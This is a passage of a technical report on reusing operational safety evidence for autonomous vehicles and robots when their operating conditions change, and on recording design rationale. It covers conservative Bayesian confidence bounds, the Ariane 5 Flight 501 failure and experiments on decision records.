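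In practice, engineers don't know the separate failure rates for wet and dry roads. Suppose they know only that the car has driven 15 million km without a failure, 5% of it in the wet. For that mix, the limit on the failure rate is 2 per 10 million km. In the worst case, all the risk is on wet roads, where the car has driven only 750,000 km. The limit for wet roads is then 3/750,000, or 40 per 10 million km. If wet driving rises to 30%, the overall limit becomes 0.3 × 40 = 12 per 10 million km.

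This is six times the old limit because the share of wet driving is six times as large. The 15 million km now count as evidence for no more than 2.5 million km driven in the new mix would. If the new mix includes snow and the car has never driven in it, the old record sets no limit on the failure rate in snow.

Engineers can make this adjustment only if their logs include the conditions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives an example of a suitable log for a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. Each entry is labelled with the conditions and the software version, such as an urban road on a dry day at 10–15 m/s with version 5.2. Reviewers also record whether the monitor intervened needlessly or failed to intervene. Salako and Muhammad found that if the type of error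 isn't recorded, claims can be dangerously optimistic even when assessors try to use the data cautiously.

### Between full credit and none

The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider it reasonable to object that this rule is too strict. Small changes can make a reliable system dangerous, but they rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though it is difficult to work out how relevant.

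In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao proposed a method in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. They define context as the system together with the conditions in which it operates, so either a software update or a move to a new city changes the context. Their method assumes that only the conditions change and the system stays the same. In their example, a car drives in one city through autumn and winter, then through spring and summer. They describe each half-year by which scenarios are possible and how often each occurs.

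Let a be the unknown probability that the car fails in a randomly chosen winter scenario, and b the same probability for summer. An assessor has to state three beliefs:

- Pr(a ≤ ε) = θ. The assessor has confidence θ that the car meets a demanding target, ε, in winter.
- Pr(b ≤ ε) = θ. The assessor has the same confidence that it meets the target in summer.
- Pr(b ≤ a) = φ. The assessor has confidence φ that summer is no worse than winter.

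Earlier safety arguments or past operation might support the beliefs about the target. Weather statistics, traffic counts and expert judgement might support the belief that summer is no worse.

Bayesian inference normally starts from a prior, a complete probability distribution for the unknown quantities, and updates it as data arrive. Few assessors could justify a complete prior for a and b. Conservative Bayesian inference instead allows every prior that fits the stated beliefs, and uses the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

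The main theorem states this as an optimisation problem. If the car completes m winter scenarios and n summer scenarios without failing, the probability of that record is

L = (1 − a)ᵐ (1 − b)ⁿ

The conservative confidence that b is no higher than a required limit r is then

C = the lowest possible value of E[L × I] / E[L]

Here E means an average over the prior, and I equals 1 if b ≤ r and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the probability that the claim is true given the data.

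The theorem contains no separate discount for old evidence, although the abstract describes that evidence as weighted. Winter and summer scenarios enter L in the same way. A winter scenario counts for less because it is direct evidence only about a, and affects the claim about b only through the assessor's beliefs.

### What a thousand winter scenarios are worth

In the worked example, the target ε is 1 failure in 10,000 scenarios, the required limit r is 1 in 1,000, θ is 0.8 and φ is 0.9. The car has completed 200 summer scenarios without failing. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that confidence in the claim rises from 0.844 with no winter scenarios to about 0.899 with 1,000. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

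The confidence figures appear to be too high. The paper omits the proof of its theorem and refers readers to similar proofs in earlier work, including that of Salako and colleagues, who derived formulas that cover the same beliefs. Those formulas give 0.827 and 0.847. Anyone can check the second figure by hand, because the prior behind it contains only four possibilities:

| Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer | Before any driving | After 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios | After 20,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios |
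|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 84.7% | 53.1% |
| 1 (always fails) | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 (never fails) | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 11.2% | 46.9% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | The same as in winter | 10% | 4.1% | 0% |

This prior fits all three beliefs, because it gives the car an 80% chance of meeting the target in each season and a 90% chance of being no worse in summer. To update it, an assessor multiplies each starting probability by L and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The claim about summer is true only in the top two rows, which now total 84.7%. Since the method has to allow for this prior, the lowest possible confidence can't be as high as 89.9%.

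The paper's estimate of the saving is closer to the calculated value. By the same formulas, an assessor with no winter evidence needs about 1,730 failure-free summer scenarios to reach 95% confidence, while one with 1,000 winter scenarios needs about 1,570. The saving is about 160 summer scenarios, somewhat more than the paper's 120, but only 9% of the total.

More winter driving doesn't always help. It reduces the number of summer scenarios needed by at most about 260, after some 2,200 winter scenarios, and then the reduction shrinks. After 20,000 failure-free winter scenarios, confidence in the claim is only 53%, and it approaches zero as more are added. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe confidence as levelling off, but their example stops at 1,000 winter scenarios.

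Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explained this effect in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. A better winter record makes it more likely that the car never fails in winter. Under this prior, any car that never fails in winter fails too often in summer. An assessor who is 90% sure that summer is no worse has not ruled this out, because the remaining 10% of doubt may apply to exactly the cars that do best in winter.

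### How sure is "no worse"?

The 2022 paper avoids the problem with a stronger belief, which it calls unconditional improvement. The assessor must have confidence φ that the new context is no worse, whatever the failure rate in the old one. A long winter record then no longer counts against the car. With an unlimited winter record, the confidence becomes

C = φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

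With the numbers from the seasonal example, an assessor who has winter evidence would need about 830 summer scenarios for 95% confidence, compared with 1,730 for an assessor who has none. A small difference in the assessor's beliefs therefore matters much more than another thousand winter scenarios.

Engineers can sometimes justify the stronger belief. If they add an independent safety monitor, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. Salako and colleagues argue similarly that if conditions change so that dangerous types of situation become rarer, and the system performs as before in each type, it should be safer overall. A drier season could be such a change if nothing else changes.

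But other things will probably change. Summer may bring more cyclists and more children playing near the road. In the worked example, adverse scenarios fall from 14% of driving in winter to 9% in summer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use this fall to justify setting φ at 0.9, but they give no rule for getting from those percentages to 0.9. If adverse scenarios were also 1.6 times as dangerous on average in summer, the fall would not reduce the number of failures in them.

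They suggest basing φ on a measure from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*. One version adds up the differences between two mixes of conditions and halves the total. For the wet-road example, it gives

½ × (|0.05 − 0.30| + |0.95 − 0.70|) = 0.25

When data about the new conditions are scarce, the method usefully gives a range instead of a single number. However, the distance is 0.25 whether wet driving rises from 5% to 30% or falls from 30% to 5%, even though the fall cuts the failure rate by 71%. The distance measures how different two mixes of conditions are, but not which is more dangerous, so engineers would also need to know which conditions cause failures to choose φ.

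The choice of φ can greatly change how much new testing is needed. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper, before road testing, an assessor is 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers in City A. After 69 million miles there without a death, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human. The company then wants to make the same claim in City B. If the assessor is certain that City B is no worse, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident of that, the car needs about 19 million fatality-free miles in City B, and at 80% it needs about 170 million.

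At 80%, the car needs more miles in City B than it did in City A, despite its good record. One reason is that the assessor has no separate belief that the car meets the target in City B, whereas the 2026 method includes one. The required mileage also depends heavily on the assessor's original belief about City A. If the assessor had started only 10% sure that the car met the target, City A alone would have required 476 million miles.

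These methods help little when a change is probably for the worse, as when the airport shuttle goes from summer into winter. Engineers would do better to adjust the old record for each condition, as in the wet-road example, and to collect new evidence in the conditions that have become more common.

### Averaging across cities

Insurers also have to set prices for cars in places where they have little data. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applies a standard insurance formula:

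estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

Z is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the amount of local data. Jang used 648 reported Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. Phoenix had the lowest rate, 2.90 crashes per million miles, and the highest weight, 0.46. Austin had the highest rate, 10.15, and the lowest weight, 0.12, so the formula reduces its estimated rate to about 6.1.

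That may be a sensible basis for an insurance price, but it is risky in a safety case, because the company would be using safer cities to improve the figures for the most dangerous one. Austin may also look worse than it is, because Jang divided the miles by each city's share of Waymo's cumulative total, which would give too few miles to a city where the service had grown quickly.

Jang also tested how well data from three of the cities predicted crashes in the fourth. Assuming a single crash rate for all the cities gave by far the worst predictions, which is further evidence against simply adding distances together. A model that gave more weight to cities with similar roads and traffic did no better than one that ignored similarity, but simulations suggested that it would take about 12 cities to show a difference. Before any local driving, the model's 95% range for Miami was 0.045 to 11.3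 crashes per million miles, which is too wide to support a useful safety claim.

### Teaching a car to drive in a new city

Some recent research tries to transfer driving ability between cities, which is a different problem from transferring evidence. In February 2026, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, introduced a method called NOMAD. It adapts a driving policy, the software that chooses a car's movements, without any recordings of people driving in the new city. Their main experiment moved a policy from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road:

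1. The policy learned to imitate recorded human driving in Boston.
2. The researchers built a simulator of Singapore from a map of its lanes, its speed limits and the density of its traffic.
3. Copies of the policy drove among one another in the simulator. They earned a reward for reaching their goals and a penalty for colliding or leaving the road. A further penalty discouraged the policy from straying too far from the human-like driving it had learned in Boston.

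In 800 nine-second Singapore scenarios, the unadapted Boston policy reached its goal 42% of the time, and the best adapted versions did so 87–94% of the time. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% of scenarios to 0.9%, and those that involved a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. A policy trained to imitate 3,200 recorded Singapore scenarios succeeded only 55% of the time.

The same training in a simulated Boston improved driving in Singapore much less, so the local map was important. A policy that trained in simulated Singapore without first imitating people reached its goals almost every time, but its driving was less realistic. The method also worked from Singapore to Boston and to Pittsburgh. These results are good evidence that much of the ability to drive in a new city can come from its map, at least in simulation.

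These results are very weak evidence of safety. The 800 scenarios amount to two hours of driving. Even with no collisions, the failure-free bound on the collision rate would have been 1.5 per hour. The policy actually collided in 0.7% of scenarios, or about 2.8 times per hour. The simulator also gave the policy the positions of nearby vehicles, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. In the main tests, the same policy controlled every moving vehicle. Wang and colleagues say that the results don't show the policy is ready for use on real roads.

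Adapting a policy also weakens the case for reusing its old record. If a car had driven safely in Boston for millions of miles and its developers then retrained it for Singapore, the record would come from a policy the car no longer used. The 2026 method doesn't cover this case, because both the system and the conditions have changed. Zhao and colleagues' 2020 method applies to a new software version only if the assessor has good reason to think it is no worse than the old one. They also note that when the learned part of a car changes, its safety system may face different failures.

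The company would therefore need new evidence from Singapore. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, proposes collecting it in stages. A company starts on a scale small enough to keep the risk acceptable, and uses each period of safe operation to justify the next expansion. For example, after 1 million km in Singapore without a failure, the bound implies that another 10,000 km would cause at most 0.03 failures on average. The company has no local record before the first kilometre, so it has to base the decision to start on simulation, other tests and the old evidence, to the extent that it still applies.

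## Recording the reasons for design decisions

To decide how far old evidence still applies, engineers need to know what the design depended on when the team collected that evidence. A test log records the conditions and results, but not why the team chose one sensor over another. That reason is part of the design rationale, which *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke et al., 1991) defines as the statements of reasoning that explain, derive and justify design decisions.

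According to Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), engineers who don't know the reasons for an old decision must either accept it blindly, although the context may have changed, or reverse it blindly and risk doing damage without realising it.

The airport shuttle's speed limit of 25 km/h in rain shows how the second mistake could happen. Suppose the original team set the limit after finding that rain cuts the range at which the camera detects pedestrians to 20 m, but the ODD doesn't include this reason. A new engineer might calculate that the shuttle needs about 36 m to stop from 40 km/h on a wet road, see that the camera detects pedestrians at 40 m by day, and conclude that the limit is needlessly low. Raising it to 40 km/h would be dangerous because the shuttle couldn't stop within the 20 m that the camera covers in rain.

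### What a record contains

A full record of that decision would start with the question of how fast the shuttle may travel in light rain. The options might be 25 km/h, 40 km/h and no service in the rain. The criteria might be that the shuttle can stop for a pedestrian and keep to its timetable.

The assumptions would cover all three parts of the operating context. They would be that rain stays below 2.5 mm/h (domain), that the shuttle can detect a person 20 m away in such rain (capability), and that the person is crossing the road, not running towards the shuttle (scenario).

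The record would also include the evidence, such as camera and braking tests, and the reason for rejecting each of the other options. It would list changes that should lead somebody to reconsider the decision, such as a new camera that detects people at 40 m in the rain.

Rejected options are easy to leave out of the record because nobody built them. But according to the University of Cape Town's *MSc-IT Study Material*, if an engineer later finds an apparently better solution, the record should show whether the original team rejected it or never considered it.

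Fischer and colleagues hold that a complete record is neither possible nor desirable. Designers make some decisions without conscious thought, many others are trivial, and writing everything down would take too much time away from designing. For an autonomous system, a sensible minimum is to record every safety-related decision that depends on an assumption about the operating context.

### Debates and comparisons

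One of the oldest methods is the issue-based information system (IBIS), which Kunz and Rittel described in 1970. As Fischer and colleagues explain it, designers raise an issue, propose answers (called "positions") and give arguments for and against each one. Their decision about which answers to accept is called the resolution. For York's office robot, an issue might be which sensor should detect furniture in the dark, and two of the positions might be LiDAR and an infrared camera.

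Fischer and colleagues identify two gaps in IBIS that matter when something changes. First, designers can't record that the answer to one issue depends on the answer to another, only that one issue is similar to or more general than another. For example, the choice of sensor depends on whether the robot has to work in the dark. Second, IBIS omits questions that nobody debated. A team may take it for granted that the robot will stay indoors, never discuss it, and choose sensors that fail in sunlight. McCall, a co-author, developed a variant that includes undebated questions and records when one answer influences another.

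A more basic problem is the effort of writing the reasons down. Between 1970 and 1980, organisations including the United Nations and the West German parliament tried IBIS, but none of the systems got past the pilot stage. McCall's team later built software for his variant of IBIS, and a physician used it full-time for 11 weeks to produce the equivalent of 500 single-spaced pages on health care policy. The physician wanted the pages themselves, but designers who were trying to make something else often found that writing took more effort than it was immediately worth. In two design courses, students recorded their reasons until they started drawing the buildings, and then it became almost impossible to get them to continue.

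*Questions, Options, and Criteria*, by MacLean, Young and colleagues, proposes a method (QOC) that emphasizes comparison more than IBIS does. Designers state a question, list the options and assess them against explicit criteria. Suppose somebody objects that the LiDAR misses transparent objects. IBIS would record this as an argument against the LiDAR, while QOC would make "detects transparent objects" a criterion for every option, so a later engineer could see whether anyone had also checked the infrared camera.

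A QOC analysis can leave out the order in which people had their ideas, because it isn't a history of the design process. But designers have to build it alongside the product, and MacLean and colleagues expect some of the benefit to come later, in redesign and reuse. The people who write the analysis may therefore not be the ones who benefit from it.

### Short records and annotated specifications

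Software developers often use a much shorter form, the architecture decision record (ADR). Michael Nygard coined the term in 2011, although the idea of a decision log is older, according to *Architecture Decision Record*. Cognitect, which published Nygard's article, recommends one or two pages per decision, in five parts:

1. **Title:** a short noun phrase.
2. **Context:** the facts and pressures behind the decision, in neutral language.
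3. **Decision:** what the team will do.
4. **Status:** whether the decision is proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded.
5. **Consequences:** all the results, including bad ones.

The consequences of one decision often become the context for the next. For instance, if the robot's team chooses a camera that needs light, the next record may cover what to do when the lamps fail.

The form has no separate place for criteria, assumptions or rejected options. An author can put them under "context" but may forget to when hurried. Slab's *Capital One Architecture Decision Description* reproduces a longer template with separate entries for assumptions and for the options considered. Van Heesch, Avgeriou and Hilliard note that the international standard for describing architectures, ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010, now also includes the idea of recording decisions.

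In *Intent Specifications*, Leveson (2000) instead has engineers write their reasons and assumptions into the system specification itself. The specification has seven linked levels, from project management and the system's purpose down to its physical parts and daily operation. Her later chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* explains the approach in detail.

Leveson's main example is TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions and tells them how to avoid one. It has to protect aircraft that are closing horizontally at up to 1,200 knots. A note under this requirement gives the assumption that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots, so two could approach each other at twice that speed. If someone builds a faster airliner, engineers can see why the requirement needs review. Leveson warns that without such notes, numbers become "gospel" and everyone is afraid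 to change them.

TCAS must also work with up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. The specification assumes that traffic might reach this density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Engineers should therefore check the assumption by about 2010, even if nobody has reported a change in traffic.

Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson, in *An Intent Specifications Model for a Robotic Software Control System*, apply the method to a robot that services the Space Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. After any temporary shutdown, a human operator controls the robot by default. The note beside this rule explains that only a person can judge whether the hangar is free of obstacles. An engineer who gives the robot better obstacle detection would know from the note to reconsider the rule. But the paper's examples don't list rejected alternatives.

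The costs in this comparison are judgements, because the descriptions of the four forms don't measure them in the same way.

| Form | Easy to find | Harder to find | Cost of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBIS | Arguments for and against each answer | Dependencies and undebated assumptions | High: designers record and link whole debates |
| QOC | How the options compare | The history of the discussion | Fairly high: designers assess the options against each criterion |
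| ADR | The current decision and those it replaced | Assumptions and rejected options, unless the author adds them | Low: one or two pages per decision |
| Intent specification | The reason for a particular requirement or number | Rejected options, unless the author adds them | Low per note, but high if engineers have to reorganise an old specification |

For an autonomous system, combining these methods seems best. A team could write short decision records that include QOC's options and criteria, and link each record to the requirements and ODD entries it concerns. Leveson notes that engineers can apply most of her principles with just a text editor and hyperlinks.

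### Reasons and safety arguments

In SACE, developers record decisions and justify them in separate documents. Hawkins and colleagues ask for three documents at each level of the design:

- **The development log** contains the key design decisions.
- **The design justification** explains how each decision helps the system meet its safety requirements, especially when parts fail or something unexpected happens. It also covers design changes that developers make after finding a potentially hazardous failure.
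- **The design review** contains the findings of someone independent of the design work, who checks for errors that could cause harm. For a high-risk system, this person may have to come from another organisation.

The safety argument cites the log, the justification and the review. Its main claim is that the design is sufficient to meet the safety requirements. One supporting claim is that each design decision is appropriate. The log lists the decisions, and the justification is evidence that they are appropriate. Another supporting claim is that the design is sufficiently free from hazardous errors, and the review is evidence for this.

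A reason for a decision is different from an argument that the result is safe. Suppose the York team had chosen its LiDAR because the university already owned one. That would explain the choice, but it would not show that the robot can detect a chair. The team would need test results for that, which it might not have had when it made the choice.

Later engineers need to know both that the LiDAR was free and why the robot is safe with it. If the team recorded only the safety argument, those engineers might assume that the LiDAR was the best available and keep it long after a better one came out. Without the safety argument, they would have no grounds for believing that the robot was safe.

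SACE is stronger on the safety argument. Its instructions for the log cover key decisions but don't mention rejected options, and the justification concerns safety requirements, not cost or convenience. A team could therefore follow the instructions and still leave out the actual reason for a choice, though the log would be a natural place to record it.

Engineers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a published decision as proof that their project complies with the rules. The Western Australian Government publishes decision records for its agencies to reuse, but warns that the records, while they support security, don't prove compliance by themselves.

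### A record for York's office robot

Osborne and Hawkins report enough about their robot's sensors to fill in much of a record. In the record below, a dagger (†) marks details added for illustration.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and status | Decision 14, version 1, accepted† |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for the robot's sensors† |
| Question | Which sensors must be working for the robot to detect static objects when there is no lighting? |
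| Options | LiDAR alone†; point cloud alone†; both; no operation in the dark† |
| Criteria | Detects the three difficult objects in darkness; lets the robot work at all light levels; keeps the cost down† |
| Decision | The minimum equipment is the LiDAR and the point cloud together. |
| Evidence | Laboratory tests with a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container, at different light levels, temperatures and angles. No single sensor detected all three under all lighting conditions. |
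| Rejected options | In darkness, the LiDAR alone missed the container† and the point cloud alone missed the chair.† Stopping in the dark would break the requirement to work at all light levels. |
| Domain assumptions | The robot works in one office building and stays out of stairways and toilets. No static object there is harder to detect than the three in the tests.† "No lighting" means 11 lux or less, for reasons nobody recorded.† |
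| Capability assumptions | An infrared camera produces the point cloud.† The robot responds to an object if either sensor detects it.† Its top speed is 1 m/s.† |
| Scenario assumptions | The robot is following a planned path with a static object in the way. Another record covers moving people.† |
| Consequences | The robot needs equipment to monitor its sensors and the light level. |
| Reopen if | The office gets new types of furniture, walls or lamps;† engineers replace a sensor or its software;† the robot gets faster or moves to another building;† or it fails to detect an object in service.† |
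| Links | ODD entries for light and static objects; the scenario of an object in the planned path; the requirement to keep a minimum distance; test report 31† |

Some of the daggers mark details missing from the published account, such as which device produces the point cloud. An infrared camera is a plausible guess, because the robot in the monitoring example is effectively blind in the dark without one. Recording this guess as an assumption lets a colleague correct it.

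The 11 lux figure comes from the same monitoring example, and applying it to the sensor tests is part of the illustration. If nobody knows where a number came from, the record should make that clear, so that a later engineer can test the number instead of assuming it is correct.

Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot whose object detector may miss translucent walls under certain conditions, and they propose adding a sensor of a different type. If the office installs translucent partitions, the team should reopen the design decision. The tests included one transparent container but no walls, so they don't show that the robot can detect the partitions.

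The building might instead get emergency lighting that keeps every corridor above 11 lux, and a manager might suggest removing one of the sensors to save money. The team couldn't decide this from the test summary, because although no single sensor worked in every condition, one might be enough in good light. They would have to look up the results for lit rooms, so the record needs a link to the full test report.

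The "reopen if" entry lists only changes that the team foresaw, so it can't replace Osborne and Hawkins's rule of reassessing the whole operating context. For example, the entry doesn't include a change of cleaning contractor, but a new contractor might use a polish that makes the floor reflective, which might affect the LiDAR.

### Keeping the records up to date

Cognitect advises developers to number decisions in order and never reuse a number. If a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record, marks it as superseded and refers readers to the replacement.

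Separating corrections from new decisions also helps in a safety-critical system. Fixing a wrong test number in decision 14 would produce version 2 of the same record, while choosing different sensors would require a new record. Each version should identify the ODD and software versions it relies on. Otherwise, if somebody added a warehouse to the ODD, the record would appear to cover a building the team had never considered. If a new decision replaces decision 14, engineers have to review every safety claim that cites decision 14.

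Links need to work in both directions, so that an engineer who edits the ODD entry for static objects can find decision 14, and one who starts from the decision can find the entry. In Navarro and colleagues' specification, the tile robot checks its position before each segment of its route. This rule is linked to the assumption that the base must stop before the laser scanner can take a reading. If a new scanner can take readings while the base is moving, engineers can follow the link from the assumption back to the rule, which they may be able to relax.

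Engineers can also use links to evaluate how sensitive a design is to changes in its requirements before any changes are made. Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist do this with tables of links in *Semantic Decoupling*.

A link alone may not be enough, however. Hawkins and colleagues want developers who link safety requirements at different levels to explain why the detailed requirements capture the intent of the more general one. A similar explanation would help with design decisions. For example, "Decision 14 depends on light level because no single sensor worked in all conditions" is much more useful than an arrow from one numbered item to another.

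### Who owns a decision

Under the UK government's *Architectural Decision Record Framework* (2025), teams that design and develop systems make architectural decisions themselves, with guidance on when to escalate those with a wider impact. A robotics team could do the same, and escalate any decision that changes the ODD or a claim in the safety case.

The owner of a decision may not be the first to know that an assumption behind it has become false. The engineer responsible for the robot's sensors owns decision 14, but the office manager, who buys the furniture, may learn about changes to the office first. It makes sense to name an owner for each important assumption as well, and to ask the office manager to report any new glass walls before building work starts.

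TCAS depends on outside organisations in the same way. It assumes that all aircraft have working transponders, which send each aircraft's identity and altitude. Leveson points out that some group has to ensure this, perhaps through each country's airspace rules.

Other assumptions need regular checks because people change how they use a system. For example, pilots can switch off TCAS's collision-avoidance instructions. The designers assumed that pilots would do so only during final approach to parallel runways. The specification links this assumption to an audit procedure, so that inspectors can find out whether pilots have started doing so in other situations.

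### Searching the records on a later project

A team that later designs a delivery robot for a hospital could find decision 14 by searching for the conditions it expects and the abilities the robot will need, such as darkness, transparent objects and the detection of static obstacles. A search for "hospital" would not find it. Searching by condition and ability works only if both projects use the same terms, or if somebody has mapped one set of terms to the other.

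The WA Government has a "Decision Finder" that matches a project's needs to relevant records. It also separates accepted designs, which agencies can use when they start a project, from proposed ones, which need the project's approval. A search of past records for the hospital robot should also include superseded decisions and rejected options, because a sensor that was too expensive for the office may be affordable for the hospital.

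The team then has to decide what it can reuse. According to the University of Cape Town's course notes on user interface design, designers can reuse a rationale unchanged if the context is the same, but should otherwise make a new decision in the light of the old one. The same rule applies here. A hospital has drip stands, wheeled beds and patients lying on trolleys, so the team would need new tests to find out whether the same two sensors are enough. It could still reuse the York researchers' question, most of their criteria and their method of testing difficult objects in the dark.

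## Whether recorded reasons help later engineers

The team designing the hospital robot would inherit decisions that other engineers made for an office. In 1996 the European Space Agency lost a rocket after its project partners reused software from an earlier rocket, along with decisions whose reasons no longer applied.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 veered off course about 37 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine, then broke up and exploded. ESA and the French space agency CNES set up an independent inquiry, and ESA presented the findings seven weeks later in *Ariane 501* (1996). The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

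1. A routine in this system aligned it with gravity and north while the rocket stood on the pad. The results were meaningless after lift-off, but the routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight.
2. The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 built up that speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew much larger than the designers had expected.
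3. The software tried to convert the number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The conversion failed and the processor shut down, as its specification required.
4. The backup unit had the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier, so the main computer had nothing to switch to.
5. The main computer treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

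Engineers had a reason for each of the decisions behind this sequence.

| Decision | Reason | Why it failed on Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the conversion unprotected | The number seemed to be physically limited or to have a large safety margin | The new flight path pushed it past the limit |
| Run the alignment routine for 50 seconds | After a late hold in the countdown, crews could restart without a realignment that takes 45 minutes or more | Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation |
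| Shut down the processor after any error | A random hardware fault would affect one unit, and the backup could take over | The software fault affected both units |

The second reason had originally been a good one. The requirement was more than ten years old, and the feature had been useful once, on a flight in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the partners kept it so that the two rockets could share software. Lions presumes they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

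The first decision was a compromise, because the partners wanted to use no more than 80% of the processor's capacity and protecting every conversion would have added to its workload. Their analysis found seven variables that could cause this kind of error, and they protected four and left three unprotected, including the one whose conversion failed.

The board found no reference to the justification in the source code. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed on the assumption, but the volume of documentation in effect hid it from outside reviewers. Yet the board praised the project's documents for their completeness and traceability.

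More documents would therefore probably not have helped. The partners lacked a figure they could compare with the new flight path. Suppose the number had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, less than a third of the limit. If it rose in proportion to horizontal speed, it would have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5, exceeding the limit. The board found no evidence that anyone had used flight path data to analyse the unprotected variables, and the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the system's specification.

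The specification also omitted the restrictions on use that followed from the design. Lions argues that stating such restrictions should be mandatory for critical equipment, and that doing so would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's flight path.

Engineers could also have exposed it in testing by feeding the system simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight, but nobody did. In the simulations of the whole rocket, they replaced the two units with software models, partly because they considered the real ones already fully qualified. The board accepted their technical arguments as valid, but saw a definite risk in relying on separate qualification or on previous use in Ariane 4.

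The board recommended that engineers identify the implicit assumptions in the code and its justification documents, and check those assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment. It also wanted these documents to receive "the same attention as code". Outside reviewers, it said, should consider the substance of the arguments rather than check that verifications had been done.

### Experiments with recorded reasons

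The Ariane accident shows how a forgotten assumption can contribute to a disaster, but not how often a good record prevents one, which researchers have seldom tried to measure. *Design rationale* (2008) concluded that, after more than 30 years of research on recording reasons, many if not most projects had received little or no empirical evaluation.

*Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (Falessi, Cantone and Becker, 2006) reports one of the clearest experiments. Fifty master's students in Rome took over an invented hospital software project whose requirements had changed and whose original designers had supposedly left. Each student made two decisions alone, one with a record of the original designers' reasons and one with only what they had decided. The record listed the goals, their importance, the options and how well each option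 met each goal. The students then reconsidered the decisions in teams of five.

| | With recorded reasons | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by individuals | 86% | 64% |
| Correct sets of decisions by teams | 67% | 11% |
| Average time for individuals | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average time for teams | 17 minutes | 19 minutes |

The differences in correctness were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The team percentages are less impressive than they sound because, after the researchers excluded one team's data, they represent six of nine teams and one of nine. A team counted as correct only if it got five related decisions right.

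Falessi and colleagues counted the most common answer as correct, and judged that it was also always the most useful one. This definition is a weakness because students with a record could see how the earlier designers had scored the options, and may have agreed with one another partly for that reason. The records were also accurate, recent and in a format that the students had practised during 11 hours of training. An engineer who opens a ten-year-old file has none of these advantages.

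An earlier experiment, published by Bratthall and colleagues in 2000, was closer to change impact analysis. Seventeen people from industry and academia worked on realistic changes to two complex embedded systems, with or without a document explaining the design. The document made their work significantly faster and more correct on one system, but the results for the other were inconclusive. Falessi and colleagues describe this as a clear improvement that was only partly statistically significant, which seems a little generous given that only one of the two systems showed a significant benefit.

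Recorded reasons also cover only some of engineers' questions. Karsenty (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, studied designers who were reusing an earlier design and had documents explaining it. According to Sutcliffe and Ryan, in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, the documents contained answers to 41% of the designers' questions, such as why the original team had made a decision and what the other options were. The unanswered questions included ones about interfaces and how the product performed its functions. Sutcliffe and Ryan describe the product as mechanical, whereas Falessi and colleagues describe it as software, so it is unclear which kind of engineering the 41% applies to.

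Kuffner and Ullman (1990) observed practising mechanical engineers modifying existing designs and concluded that ordinary design documentation also typically lacks some of the information such engineers look for. An engineer who inherits the airport shuttle would therefore need both an explanation of the wet-weather speed limit and a description of how the braking system works, preferably linked.

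In a later experiment with ten experienced software architects, described in *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture*, better explanations accompanied better designs. This is weak evidence that writing reasons down improves a design, because a skilled architect may be good at both. The result also concerns the architects who wrote the explanations, not the engineers who inherit them.

Overall, the experiments suggest that an accurate record can help people who didn't make the original decision. However, none of the experiments followed a product for years or measured whether it became safer.

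### The cost of writing and the problem of old records

The strongest practical objection is that the people who write the records often don't benefit from them. Sutcliffe and Ryan taught QOC, the method of questions, options and criteria, to about 12 software designers at one company, then asked them to design a safety device for a gas jet. In the 15-minute exercise, 31% of the discussion was about the method itself. Eight months later, none of the designers who gave feedback had used it again. Most said they had lacked the opportunity, but none expected to use it in future either, partly because they found it "too time consuming for the benefits".

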